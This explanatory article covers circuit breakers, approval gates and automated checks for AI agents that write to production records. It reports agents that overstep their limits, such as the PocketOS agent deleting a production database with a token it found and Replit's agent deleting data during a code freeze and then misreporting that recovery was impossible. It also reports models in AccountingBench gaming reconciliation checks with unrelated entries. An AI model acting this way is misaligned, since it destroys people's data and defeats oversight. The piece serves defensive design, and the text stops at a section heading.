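# Circuit breakers and human approval gates for AI systems that write to production records

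## What a circuit breaker and an approval gate do

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as running commands or calling other software, and carries them out with little step-by-step direction from a person. Organisations now let agents post ledger entries, update patient charts, change customer accounts and alter live databases. A circuit breaker stops a whole stream of an agent's changes when some condition suggests that something is going wrong. An approval gate holds a single change until a person decides on it. Both ideas are older than AI. The breaker comes from electrical wiring, and offices have long asked for a second signature on large payments. Agents make both controls harder to design because they can make changes faster than anyone can read them.

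### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental businesses use for reservations, payments and customer records. The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Jer Crane. He was using Cursor, a coding tool, with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was working on a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system in which developers try things out, when it found login details that did not match. To fix the mismatch, it deleted a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider, although nobody had asked it to delete anything.

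To delete the volume, the agent needed an API token, which serves as a password when one program calls another. It found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created this token to add and remove web domains, but it could also be used to delete volumes. The agent sent Railway a single request. Railway's interface required no confirmation, and the volume turned out to hold the production database. The deletion took nine seconds.

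The volume-level backups were stored on the same volume and disappeared with it, which left Crane with a three-month-old copy. The next morning, people arrived to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

The deletion happened on Friday 24 April, the date given in the AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* page and Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. Crane wrote that it happened "yesterday afternoon", on a Friday, and Jacobs (2026), in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, shows his post with the date 25 April. Farrant (2026), in *An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds*, puts the deletion on the 25th by counting back two days from Monday 27 April. Farrant also reports an outage of more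 than 30 hours, but in Crane's post, 30 hours is how long he had waited for Railway to tell him whether it could recover the data. By then his customers were already working from the old backup, with large gaps in their records. Crane doesn't say how long they had no service at all.

Railway recovered the data, although early reports said the loss was permanent. Crane announced the recovery on 27 April, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data back* (2026) describes it as apparently complete. Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, differs from Crane's on two points. Crane wrote that every Railway token was in effect all-powerful. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed, but the screens for creating one did not make the choice obvious, and PocketOS had ended up with the widest kind.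 He also says that Railway kept disaster backups offsite, and that the deletion had only made the ordinary backups look unavailable. Crane had little chance of knowing this, since a Railway employee had told another customer, who lost a volume on 13 April, that a deletion through the API was immediate and permanent, in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026).

Railway already had protections that might have prevented the loss. Its dashboard delayed every volume deletion by 48 hours and let users review a batch of changes before any took effect. The agent sent its request straight to the API, where neither protection applied. Railway soon extended the 48-hour delay to API deletions and listed the change in its *Changelog #0288* (2026). Agents mostly work through the API, so a control that covers only the dashboard does not restrain them.

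Written rules in Crane's project settings and in Cursor's standing instructions to the model also prohibited destructive commands that the user had not requested. When Crane asked for an explanation afterwards, the agent listed the rules it had broken, and the press gave this "confession" a lot of attention. The list is weak evidence about the cause, because a language model can give a plausible explanation of a past action even if the explanation is wrong. Crane's conclusion that "System prompts are advisory, not enforcing" does not depend on the list.

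The same thing had happened nine months earlier, when an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives. The AI Incident Database dates the incident to 18 July 2025. Fortune reported that the deletion happened during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the system. The data belonged to the company SaaStr, whose article *Replit's new release address most of the challenges we hit vibe coding* reports eleven warnings to the agent in capital letters and says that development and production shared one database. The agent also wrongly said that nobody could restore the data, but SaaStr's founder, Jason Lemkin, then recovered it by hand.

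### Records, writes, checks and flags

A *production record* is an entry in the live system an organisation acts on, such as a patient chart, a ledger or a customer account. A *write* creates, changes or deletes a production record. The PocketOS request was one write by this definition, although it removed a whole company's records, so the number of writes is a poor measure of the harm they can do.

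A *check* is an automated test that a proposed write must pass before it takes effect. A check on an invoice might compare the total with the sum of its line items. A *flag* is the check's report that a write failed the test.

A *circuit breaker* is a control outside the AI system that stops a stream of writes when a set condition is met and keeps it stopped until a restart rule is satisfied. An *approval gate* holds one proposed write until a person approves, edits or rejects it.

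A circuit breaker has to be outside the AI system to stop it reliably. The code freeze at Replit and the rules at PocketOS were instructions in the model's input, and the software would still execute a command they forbade. An approval gate also has to be outside the system. Crane proposes that destructive operations require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete, such as typing the volume's name, but an agent can type a name. His other suggestion, approval through a separate channel such as a text message, does make a gate, provided the agent has no access to that channel.

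### Where the breaker comes from

Fuses came before circuit breakers. A fuse holds a thin filament that melts when too much current flows, and someone then has to replace it. A breaker commonly uses an electromagnet to open the circuit, so people can reset and reuse it, as Particular Software's *Protect your software with the circuit breaker design pattern* explains. Under the definition above, a breaker likewise needs both a condition for tripping and a rule for turning back on.

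Stock exchanges used the term "circuit breaker" before programmers did. After the crash of October 1987, American exchanges introduced market-wide trading halts for when prices fall too far. Under current rules, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close pauses trading for fifteen minutes during most of the session, and a 20% fall ends trading for the day. Trading firms need a similar control on their own orders, which Knight Capital lacked when its faulty software flooded the market in 2012.

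Writers usually trace the software circuit breaker to *Release It!*, a book by the engineer Michael Nygard, which Hunt (2007), in *Cascading Failures*, described as new in May of that year. Nygard's chapter on the pattern, O'Reilly's *Pattern5.2 Circuit Breaker*, begins with the early days of house wiring. People plugged in too many appliances, which seemed independent but shared a wire. The heat in the wire rose with the square of the current, and some houses burned down. Fowler, in *Circuit Breaker*, credits Nygard with making the pattern popular. Brooker (2022) notes that people commonly name Nygard as its inventor too, but doubts that anyone has established this.

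The software breaker deals with cascading failure. When one service slows down, the programs that call it wait and try again. The extra load slows the service further, and soon the callers fail as well. Fowler's remedy is to wrap the call in an object that counts failures. Once the count passes a threshold, the object trips, and from then on it returns an immediate error for every call without contacting the service. Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker Pattern* describes the same object as a proxy that uses the number of recent failures to determine whether to pass a request on.

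A breaker of this kind would not have helped PocketOS. It counts technical failures, such as errors and timeouts, but Railway's API received a deletion request with a valid token and carried it out without error. Most wrong writes also succeed technically. For example, a ledger will accept an invoice posted to the wrong account. A breaker for production records therefore has to count something about the content of the writes, such as flags from checks or corrections that staff make later. This makes it more like the trading halt, which responds to price movements even if the exchange's computers are working perfectly.

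Brooker objects that a circuit breaker turns a partial failure into a complete one, whereas engineers design large modern systems to fail partially, so that some customers still get service when others do not. The same objection applies to records. Suppose an agent misreads the invoices of one supplier that has changed the layout of its forms. A breaker that stops the agent altogether also stops it from processing every other supplier's invoices, which it reads correctly. Stopping the agent is sometimes still the right choice, but the more work one breaker covers, the more correct work it interrupts.

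(In machine-learning research, "circuit breakers" also names an unrelated safety method, which interrupts the internal representations that lead a model to harmful outputs.)

### Stopping a stream and holding one write

The main differences between the two controls are what triggers them and what they act on. A circuit breaker acts on a stream of writes and responds to a signal that a machine can compute, such as a rate of flags above some limit or a breach of a rule like "no more than fifty deletions an hour". It doesn't require a judgment about any particular write. An approval gate acts on one write and requires a person to judge it, which may depend on information that no automated check can access, such as what the supplier said on the phone that morning.

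The PocketOS deletion is a case for an approval gate, because a single request left nothing to protect. A rate-based breaker has to let several writes through before it can measure a rate. It could be set to trip at the first attempt to delete a production volume, but then the check that recognises and blocks the attempt would prevent the deletion, and the breaker would only stop whatever the agent tried next.

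*'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that in September 2026 an agent running in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. At more than 400 files a second, no reviewer could have approved the deletions one at a time. A breaker with a limit of fifty deletions would have saved nearly all the files, provided it could count them individually. If an agent deletes a whole folder with one command, a breaker that counts commands registers only one event, which is the same problem as in the PocketOS case.

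Some errors are visible only across many postings. If an agent starts posting every freight charge to the office supplies account, each posting is small and plausible, and a reviewer who sees only one may well approve it. But two hundred postings to that account in a morning, when ten is normal, are a strong sign of a problem. Other errors are easier to see in a single record. An invoice entered as 90,000 instead of 9,000 barely changes any daily rate, but a person who knows the supplier would catch it at a glance.

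The controls also use different resources. A breaker uses almost none while it stays closed, but when it trips, it delays every write behind it, including correct ones. A gate takes some of a person's attention each time it is used, and attention runs short well before computing power does.

### Hard and soft stops, failing open and failing closed

A *hard stop* is a block that the person at the screen cannot override, while a *soft stop* is a warning that they can. If an invoice looks like a duplicate, a soft stop lets the clerk give a reason and post it anyway, but a hard stop refuses the posting until someone with different permissions has changed the underlying record. Both terms are common in hospital ordering software, and both presuppose a human user. An agent can often get past a soft stop by resending the request with the override switched on. Designers should therefore use soft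 stops for human reviewers and hard stops for any check the agent meets directly.

The controls are software and will sometimes break. A control *fails closed* if writes stop while it is down and *fails open* if they continue. Neither is safe in every setting. When the check on a ledger crashes, delaying invoices for a few hours seldom hurts anyone, so failing closed makes sense. In a hospital, failing closed could delay an urgent drug order.

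Designers can easily build a control that fails open by accident, so that writes get through when supervision is weakest. If a breaker trips on the rate of flags and the check that raises them crashes, the rate falls to zero, as it would if there were nothing to flag, and the breaker doesn't trip. A gate that approves any write not reviewed within an hour fails open whenever the reviewers are busy or asleep.

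### A running example

The costs of these controls depend on a few quantities, and the later calculations use one invented example. In it, a company has an agent that reads incoming invoices and proposes postings to the ledger. A posting is *materially wrong* if the amount, account or supplier is wrong enough that the company would want it corrected.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Postings the agent proposes | 2,000 in an eight-hour day |
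| Postings that are materially wrong | 1% |
| Wrong postings that the check flags | 90% |
| Correct postings that the check flags | 5% |
| Time a person needs to review one posting | 4 minutes |

These are round numbers for easy arithmetic, and a real company would have to measure its own. A *false alarm* is a correct posting that the check flags. A *missed error* is a wrong posting that the check doesn't flag, or one that it flags and a reviewer then approves. The 90% is a share of the wrong postings and the 5% is a share of the correct ones, which are far more numerous. So neither percentage is the chance that a flagged posting is wrong, which is what a reviewer with a queue of flags most needs to know.

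## Sort the writes by harm and by whether they can be undone

A team needs a list of the writes the agent can make before it can decide which ones to stop or hold. The list should start from the agent's credentials, because the agent's instructions describe only what people want it to do. The PocketOS token, for example, allowed far more than the job Crane had created it for. For each credential, the team lists every operation the receiving system will accept, including those nobody plans to use. It also notes what each operation triggers, such as an email to a patient or a nightly copy to another database.

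An operation's name is often too broad to sort by. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) gives the example of a command that sets how many copies of a program should run. Most values are routine, but zero shuts the program down. Similarly, the same ledger operation can post an invoice for 90 or for 90,000. An operation therefore needs several lines in the list if the harm it can do depends on the values the agent enters.

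Writes to the agent's own settings belong on the list too. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes scientific computing agents that can edit files in the user's project folders without asking. They must always ask before editing files elsewhere in the user's home folder, because an agent that edits its own configuration could change its own permissions.

Each write then goes into one of four tiers. An *automatic* write takes effect once it passes the checks. An *automatic with notice* write does too, but someone is notified and has time to reverse it. An *approval required* write waits for a person to approve it. The agent's credentials don't permit a *forbidden* write, so a person who needs it done does it under their own account.

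### Four questions for each write

The most important question is whether anyone can undo the write. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three requirements for restoring a record exactly. Someone must have saved the earlier state in full, whoever is responsible for the write must be able to restore that state without another person's help, and no outside party can have seen, received or acted on the changed record. An audit log can meet the first requirement while the write fails the other two. A write that fails any of them should wait for approval, unless a later write can cancel it and the organisation accepts the consequences of doing so.

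The sorting also depends on how quickly someone would notice an error, because an undo has to happen before anyone relies on the record. Suppose an agent wrongly changes a supplier's bank account on Monday, the company pays its suppliers on Friday, and the accounts team checks the payments at the end of the month. Restoring the old account number from the history takes a few seconds, but by then the money has gone to the wrong account.

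The team then asks how far the error would spread to other systems. A customer's address may feed billing, shipping and marketing, and correcting it in one place can leave wrong copies in the others. Finally, the team asks how many records one call changes. A call that updates a single account needs a different tier from one that updates every account matching a filter, even if both use the same operation.

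The answer about whether a write can be undone sets its starting tier, and the other three answers can only raise it. None of the four measures how serious one wrong record would be, and a single wrong allergy entry can matter more than a thousand wrong mailing preferences. Waghmare and Sufi warn that an action can cause serious harm before anyone compensates for it, so the team has to judge severity separately.

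### Why "reversible" is often wrong

Many writes have effects that an undo button or a refund function may not reverse. A nurse may give a drug based on a wrong chart entry before anyone corrects it. Once a payment has left the bank, the company may need the recipient's cooperation to get it back, which is why *Task-State Governance* (2026) classes financial settlement as irreversible. If a message reaches the wrong patient, that patient still knows what it said even if the sender deletes it. *L3M* (2026), a design for software that runs agents, puts such cases in a separate class called "agent-reversible", meaning that the software can restore the agent's own state but the outside world may already have seen the effect.

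Waghmare and Sufi's own work shows how easily people overrate reversibility. They drafted labels for 536 tools that agents can call, on a scale from R0 for reading to R4 for disclosures and anything unrecognised. Sufi then reviewed 150 of the tools, including all 31 that the draft had labelled R1, meaning exactly restorable. Sufi gave that label to only two tools in the whole sample, and rated 67 tools as harder to undo than the draft had and six as easier. This is weak evidence about the right labels, because Sufi is a co-author and approved most of the ratings in batches from an AI system's suggestions. Some of the disagreement also came from different assumptions about who might see a change and who could repair it, which a team sorting its own writes will also have to settle.

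Restoring an old copy can also do damage. In Waghmare and Sufi's file experiments, restoring the saved version erased legitimate edits made after the agent's. In a database test, removing a table that the agent had created also erased a row added later. The database then exactly matched its state before the agent acted, so comparing the two would have revealed nothing wrong.

Some writes can be undone only for a limited time. *POLAR* (2026), a method for screening agents' actions, scores each way of undoing an action between 0 and 1. An exact inverse scores its full weight, *w*. An undo that only compensates for the action scores *w* × (1 − *loss*), or 0.8 if *w* is 1 and *loss* is 0.2. An undo that works only within some limit scores *w* while the limit holds and 0 afterwards. An order that a customer can cancel within 24 hours would therefore count as fully reversible on the first day and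 irreversible after that. External side effects always score 0.

### Make the write easier to undo before adding a reviewer

A team can often move a write to a lower tier by keeping it out of the live record at first. For example, the agent can write its postings to a *staging table*, a holding area with the same columns as the ledger, and a separate job copies them across at a set time if they pass the checks. Until then, undoing a posting means deleting a row that nobody has relied on. A draft clinical note offers the same protection if staff don't act on it before a clinician signs it. Podala Narasimha recommends pairing every tool that changes a live system with another that only proposes the change.

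*Soft deletion* hides a record and marks it as deleted, and a separate process permanently deletes it after a waiting period. Railway's 48-hour delay works this way. *Versioned records* keep every earlier state, so one entry can be restored without rolling back the whole database. The restore should first check whether the entry has changed since the agent's write. When Waghmare and Sufi merged the old version with later edits, the merge worked if the edits were in separate paragraphs, and the software deferred the decision if they overlapped.

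In a ledger, the usual remedy is a *compensating entry*, a new write that cancels the effect of an earlier one without erasing it. Database engineers use a similar idea, the saga, in which each step of a long process has another step that can cancel it. *Revisable by Design* (2026) applies sagas to agents and traces the idea to Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987). A compensating entry corrects the balance but not any report sent out in the meantime.

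Backups help only if the agent's credentials can't delete them, unlike the ordinary backups at PocketOS. Waghmare and Sufi require the system to confirm, before the write goes ahead, that it has saved the earlier state. If the save fails, the write returns to its stricter class.

Narrow credentials limit the harm even when the other protections fail. If the agent's database account can only add rows to the staging table, the agent can't delete a ledger entry. *L3M* moves a tool to a lower-risk tier when the tool's token limits all of its effects in advance. None of these measures can undo a disclosure, so messages to people outside the organisation stay in a high tier however good the backups are.

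### Published tier schemes

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) sorts actions by reversibility and impact, and checks every action against deny rules before allow rules. Deny rules block dangerous actions, and allow rules approve low-risk ones. Anything left, including an action that nobody has classified, goes to a person. Because the deny rules run first, a broad allow rule can't override a denial. *Agentao* (2026), another design for running agents, also applies some denials before its ordinary rules.

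*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) proposes three tiers: automatic approval, notice and required approval. In the notice tier, the user has a short time, such as 30 seconds, to cancel the action. This may suit one person watching one agent, but the invoice agent in the running example proposes a posting every 14 seconds on average, and a person needs four minutes to review each one. A notice about a production record is more useful if the cancellation window stays open until someone relies on the record, for instance until the next payment run.

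Roitman's sample code also has a risky default. It lists the tools that need approval, so a new tool runs without approval until someone adds it to the list. If someone forgot to add the tool in Huang and Zhou's scheme, its actions would go to a person instead. However, their scheme has no notice tier, and Roitman's has no forbidden tier.

Podala Narasimha's scheme also depends on the environment the agent is working in:

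| What the agent does | Development | Staging | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe (read) | automatic | automatic | automatic |
| Propose a change | automatic | automatic | automatic, but a person reviews the proposal before it takes effect |
| Act (change something directly) | automatic | notice | approval |
| Destroy (delete) | approval | approval | denied |

The column should depend on which system the write reaches. The PocketOS agent was working in staging, but its deletion took effect in production. The "act" row also needs more detail for production records. Servers may need only a few direct changes a day, which a person can approve, but the invoice agent's 2,000 daily postings would all fall into the same cell. A company would have to divide that cell using the four questions. Podala Narasimha reports no measurements of how well the scheme works.

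### What existing products ask people to approve

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveyed 59 academic papers, 21 agent products and 26 security plugins as of April 2026. Fifteen of the products can pause an agent until a person approves its next action. Most request approval for one command or call at a time, as Claude Code does for shell commands and ChatGPT Actions does for calls to outside services. Devin, a coding agent, requests approval for a plan and later for the finished code changes. Some products also let a user approve a whole session at the start.

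The person asked to approve an action often gets little information about it. Wang and colleagues found that ChatGPT Actions and Manus, a general-purpose agent, ask for permission with almost no context by default, while many other products show the raw command. A few show the exact changes to a file, but mostly when the agent is editing code.

The most common way to reduce approval requests is an "always allow" button. One click in effect moves all future actions of the same kind into the automatic tier, and Wang and colleagues observe that users rarely narrow these permissions later. Another method is a sandbox, an isolated area where the agent can work without asking. Anthropic reports that this cut approval requests in Claude Code by 84%. An agent that updates a live ledger can't do all its work in a sandbox, but a staging table can provide some of the same benefit.

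Wang and colleagues would prefer products to use risk to decide when to ask for approval. They write that no product has adopted the risk screening researchers propose, but they also report that OpenAI's coding agent Codex approximates it and that the coding tool Cursor asks only above a risk threshold. They worked from public documents and covered mainly coding, computer-use and enterprise platforms, so their counts describe what the products offer. A hospital or bank may configure its agents differently.

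### Eight writes, sorted

The table applies the four questions to some common writes. The examples are invented, and an organisation with different safeguards could reasonably choose other tiers.

| Write | Tier | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Save a visit summary as an unsigned draft | Automatic | Staff don't act on it until a clinician signs it, and deleting it leaves the chart unchanged. |
| Remove a penicillin allergy from a chart | Approval required | The history keeps the old entry, but someone could prescribe penicillin before anyone notices. |
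| Send a test result to a patient | Approval required | The sender can't make the patient forget it, and it may go to the wrong person. |
| Merge two patients' charts | Forbidden | One call mixes many entries, other systems may copy the result, and later entries make it harder to separate. |
| Add an invoice to a staging table | Automatic | The ledger hasn't changed, and the checks still have to run. |
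| Post a small invoice from a known supplier | Automatic with notice | A compensating entry can cancel it, and staff have until the next payment run to notice an error. |
| Change a supplier's bank account | Approval required | The change touches one field, but every later payment goes to the new account. |
| Delete a posted ledger entry | Forbidden | A compensating entry does the job and preserves the history. |

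A large invoice would go in the approval tier, even though the agent posts it with the same operation as a small one. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), a design for controlling agents in companies, also sends high-value transactions and permanent blocks on bank accounts to a person.

### Sorting too coarsely or too finely

Tiers that are too coarse put harmless writes in the same group as dangerous ones. *SemaClaw* (2026), a design for personal agents, lets the agent's internal tools run freely and by default requires approval for every call to an external one. This rule would hold all 2,000 of the invoice agent's daily postings, which would take more than 130 hours to review. The company would probably then allow all postings without review, including the mistaken invoice for 90,000.

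Adding more classes doesn't necessarily reduce the number of approval requests. Waghmare and Sufi applied several approval rules to recordings of earlier agent runs. In 1,209 runs without an attack, their own scheme would have produced 1,904 requests, compared with 1,895 for a rule based on whether the agent was reading or writing. Their scheme requires approval for everything from R2 upwards, so it avoids requests only when writes are exactly restorable. A rule covering only severe actions would have produced 1,087 requests. But among 29 successful attacks that they could trace to a particular action, that rule would have held the action for approval in only nine, compared with 18 for the read/write rule and all 29 for their own scheme. The 11 that their scheme would have held beyond the read/write rule depended on treating visits to web pages as possible leaks.

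Very fine sorting has a different drawback, which Huang and Zhou describe as a maintenance burden. Every new field, supplier type or spending limit adds rules that people have to keep consistent. Podala Narasimha's paper contains a small inconsistency of this kind. Its table makes direct changes automatic in development, but its sample rules would block an agent from changing the number of running copies there, because they permit that command only in production, with approval. Precise limits also leave gaps. If postings above 1,000 need approval, an agent could post an invoice for 1,800 as two entries of 900 without approval. A single limit on each supplier's daily total would catch this.

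## Write the checks that decide whether a write may proceed

Writes in the two automatic tiers take effect before anyone reads them, so only the checks can keep a wrong one out of the ledger. A database can test whether a date is valid almost instantly, but a comparison with a bank statement may have to wait for the statement. It makes sense to run the fastest checks first and stop at the first failure, so that the slower checks run only on writes that have passed the others.

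### From the cheapest check to the dearest

The simplest checks test the form of a record. A database can refuse an invoice if it already has one with the same number from the same supplier, or a lab result if it has no patient identifier. When the database enforces these constraints, they apply to every program that writes to it, so an agent can't skip them. However, PyCon Lithuania's *Write-Audit-Publish Pattern in Modern Data Pipelines* (2024) warns that most constraints in data warehouses, the large databases companies use for analysis, are only informational. The warehouse stores the rule but still accepts rows that break it.

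Domain rules test whether a record makes sense in its subject area. In double-entry bookkeeping, the debits in an entry must equal the credits. In a hospital, a dose should be within the usual range for the drug, and the name and date of birth on an order should match the patient's chart. These rules run quickly, but an expert has to write and maintain them, and each one catches only the errors it describes. An entry that posts a freight invoice to office supplies still balances, and a dose of 10 mg may be within the range even though the doctor ordered 5 mg. *Evaluating Financial Literacy of Large Language Models through Domain Specific Languages* (Figueroa, Grundmann and colleagues, 2025) sorts ledger transactions written by language models into 12 error classes, so a balance test covers only a small part of what can go wrong.

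The next kind of check compares the write with its source document. For an invoice, it compares the supplier, invoice number and total with the scan. For a patient chart, it might compare a new medication list with the discharge letter the agent was summarising. This would catch an invoice for 9,000 entered as 90,000, if the check reads the scan correctly. It wouldn't catch an error in the document itself, such as a charge for goods that never arrived.

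Reconciliation compares the record with one that another system or organisation keeps. Accountants compare the cash account with the bank statement, and a pharmacist can compare the medications in a chart with what the pharmacy dispensed. An agent is unlikely to pass this check by accident, because it has no part in producing the other record. However, the check often finds an error only after the write has taken effect. A bank statement, for example, shows payments that have already left the account.

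The most expensive check is usually a second language model that judges the proposed write. It can check things that are hard to write as rules, such as whether a visit summary contradicts the transcript of the visit, or whether the description on an invoice fits the account. *AuditBench* tests models on a similar financial task, using real financial tables combined with synthetic transactions. The models must match errors in the statements to the accounting standards they violate. Each call to a model judge costs money and takes time, and the same model may give different verdicts on the same posting.

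### Write, audit, publish

The checks need to run before anyone relies on the data. Data engineers do this with a sequence called *write-audit-publish*. According to Moffatt's *Data Engineering Patterns*, a 2017 talk about data quality at Netflix popularised it. A program first writes new data to an area that downstream users don't read, such as a staging table. Automated checks then audit the data there, and a final step publishes whatever passes.

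Another option is a *branch*, a separate version of a table that starts identical to the live one and can change without affecting it. The documentation for Apache Iceberg, an open-source format for large tables, describes how to write to an audit branch, validate the changes and move the live table forward to match the branch. Tabular's *Write – Audit – Publish (WAP) Pattern* gives a financial example. After new transfers update a branch of an accounts table, a query looks for account numbers that appear more than once. If it finds none, the branch becomes the live version. Otherwise, the team deletes the branch.

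AWS compares write-audit-publish with a *dead-letter queue*, which sends valid records straight to the live table and invalid ones to a separate queue for someone to examine. Valid records become available sooner this way, but if several programs write to the table, each may apply the rules differently. Write-audit-publish keeps the rules in one place but adds some delay.

AWS demonstrates the sequence with room temperatures. Its rule accepts readings between −10 and 50°C, so it rejects a faulty reading of 105°C but would accept a faulty reading of 40°C, even though the rooms are normally at about 25°C. The demonstration then removes the rejected readings and publishes the rest. Removing individual readings is reasonable for thermometers, but a ledger shouldn't receive an entry's debit without its credit.

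*GitLake* (Sheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a data platform, made by the company Bauplan, in which each run writes to a temporary branch and one merge then publishes all the updated tables or none of them. Without this, a run that failed halfway could leave one new table alongside two old ones, each valid on its own but inconsistent together.

Sheng and colleagues also used a formal model to find a way the design could fail. A failed run leaves its branch open for debugging. If another agent starts a new branch from it and later merges the new branch into the live data, the half-finished work gets published. They leave the solution to future work, but a partial safeguard is to run the checks on the exact state the merge would publish, wherever the branch came from.

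*Safe, Untrusted, "Proof-Carrying" AI Agents* (Tagliabue and Greco, 2025) describes a prototype in which an agent repairs a broken data pipeline on a branch. The data's owner writes a function that examines the branch, and the software merges the branch only if the function returns yes. Some models, such as GPT-5-mini, failed to repair the pipeline, but their failures didn't disrupt the platform. The evidence is thin, since Tagliabue and Greco work for Bauplan and simulated only one kind of fault. The design also requires that the agent lack permission to merge its own branch, since otherwise it could bypass the function.

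Branches also help after the checks miss an error. *Building a Correct-by-Design Lakehouse* (2026) describes starting a debugging branch from the data as it was when an earlier run began. A team can then repeat the run and work out which check should have caught the error.

Sheng and colleagues report that creating a branch takes about 80 milliseconds or less in 95% of cases, even with hundreds of thousands of new branches a week. They expect verification to become the bottleneck, which makes it tempting to have another model do the reviewing.

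### Checkers that repeat the writer's mistakes

Suppose a supplier changes its form and the invoice agent mistakes the order number for the total. If the checker is the same model reading the same scan, it may well make the same mistake and conclude that the posting is correct. If the agent and the checker share a prompt that says all amounts are in euros, neither may notice an invoice in dollars. Even two very different models will agree on the wrong bank account if both look it up in the same outdated supplier list.

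In the running example, the check misses 2 of the 20 wrong postings each day. A second check that also catches 90% of wrong postings would reduce this to 0.2 a day, or one per working week, if the two checks missed postings independently. If both missed the same postings, ten a week would still get through, and the second check would add only false alarms.

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested how much a checker helps when it resembles the writer. They had 37 models solve problems and judge solutions across nine sets of tasks, including mathematics, logic puzzles and factual questions. Their measure, *verifier gain*, is the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the share of all answers that are correct. In the running example, 99% of all postings are correct. Of the 1,883 postings that the check doesn't flag, 1,881 (99.9%) are correct, so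 the gain is about 0.9 percentage points.

Models gained the least from checking their own answers and the most from having a model of another family check them. Models that were better at solving the problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family. Lu and colleagues suggest that newer reasoning models gain little from another check because they already check their work while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of answers from the Qwen3 models, compared with 1–2% of those from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models.

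A checker from another company still isn't independent of the writer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even if they came from different companies. Upgrading both the writer and the checker may therefore reduce errors but make the remaining ones harder for the checker to catch.

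Adding more checkers doesn't solve this. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other or contradicts it. He estimated how many independent judges the panel was worth with a standard formula:

*effective judges* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

Here *k* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges at that correlation can't raise this above 1/*r*, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have agreed on a wrong answer. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that a different panel, with ten judges, was equivalent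 to about 3.5 independent judges.

A majority vote can even do worse than one good model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but wrong answers could still win the vote because the models that were wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

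Models' errors are also correlated outside multiple-choice tests. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured an average error correlation of 0.77 between three models on 568 forecasts. It gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical range for human forecasters, but those figures come from earlier research, so the comparison is loose.

None of these studies measured checks on ledgers or charts, so their exact numbers may not apply there. In Kohli's test, an answer counted as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 human annotators, and he deliberately included many items on which the annotators disagreed. But models shared errors in all of these studies, across quite different tasks.

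An organisation can measure whether its own checker favours the writer's mistakes. *Verification Mirage* (2026), which concerns questions about medical images, describes a suitable method. The method gives each checker only wrong answers, so every acceptance is a mistake. It then compares how often the checker accepts its own wrong answers with how often it accepts those of other models, after adjusting for how lenient the checker is in general and how convincing each model's errors are. A company could do the same with a few hundred postings it knows are wrong. If the checker favours the writer's mistakes, new evidence, such as a delivery record, will probably help more than another model reading the same scan.

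### Passing the check without being right

A test called AccountingBench shows how an agent can pass a reconciliation even when its books are wrong. Penrose Labs, a group of AI researchers in New York, published it in the summer of 2025, according to Lee in *AI In Accounting*. The test used one year of a real business's financial data to see whether popular models could close the books, according to Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)*. Closing the books means recording everything that belongs to a period and making sure the balances agree with outside records, such as bank statements.

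Penrose reported that the best models did well in the early months but accumulated errors over the year. When the balances didn't match, some models used unrelated transactions to make up the difference.

Suppose the bank balance is 1,200 higher than the ledger's cash account because nobody recorded a supplier's refund. If the agent posts 1,200 as sales income, the balances match and the reconciliation passes, but the company now reports sales it never made. The discrepancy that would have led someone to the refund is also gone, and the next month starts from the wrong figures. A better check would require a source document for every entry the agent makes during reconciliation.

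Retries can produce a similar result even if the agent isn't trying to get around the check. Suppose the agent can't read an invoice and submits a different wrong posting after each flag. The check in the running example misses 10% of wrong postings, so if the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts passes is 1 − 0.9^*n*, or 41% after five attempts and 65% after ten. A limit of one or two retries, after which the invoice goes to a person, prevents most of this. Detailed error messages can make the problem worse, because they help the agent find postings that pass, whether or not they are correct.

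The models in AccountingBench are now more than a year old. DualEntry's *Elon Musk's Grok Beat ChatGPT & Claude at Accounting* (2026) reports that the best of 42 newer models scored 84.2% on accounting tasks. The best of 19 models in an earlier round scored 77.3%, according to Accounting Today's *Generalist AI gets a C+ in accounting*. DualEntry sells accounting software, so it has an interest in showing that general models need it. Its scores also come from a mixture of tasks, so they aren't error rates for a particular company's postings.

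### How many flags are real

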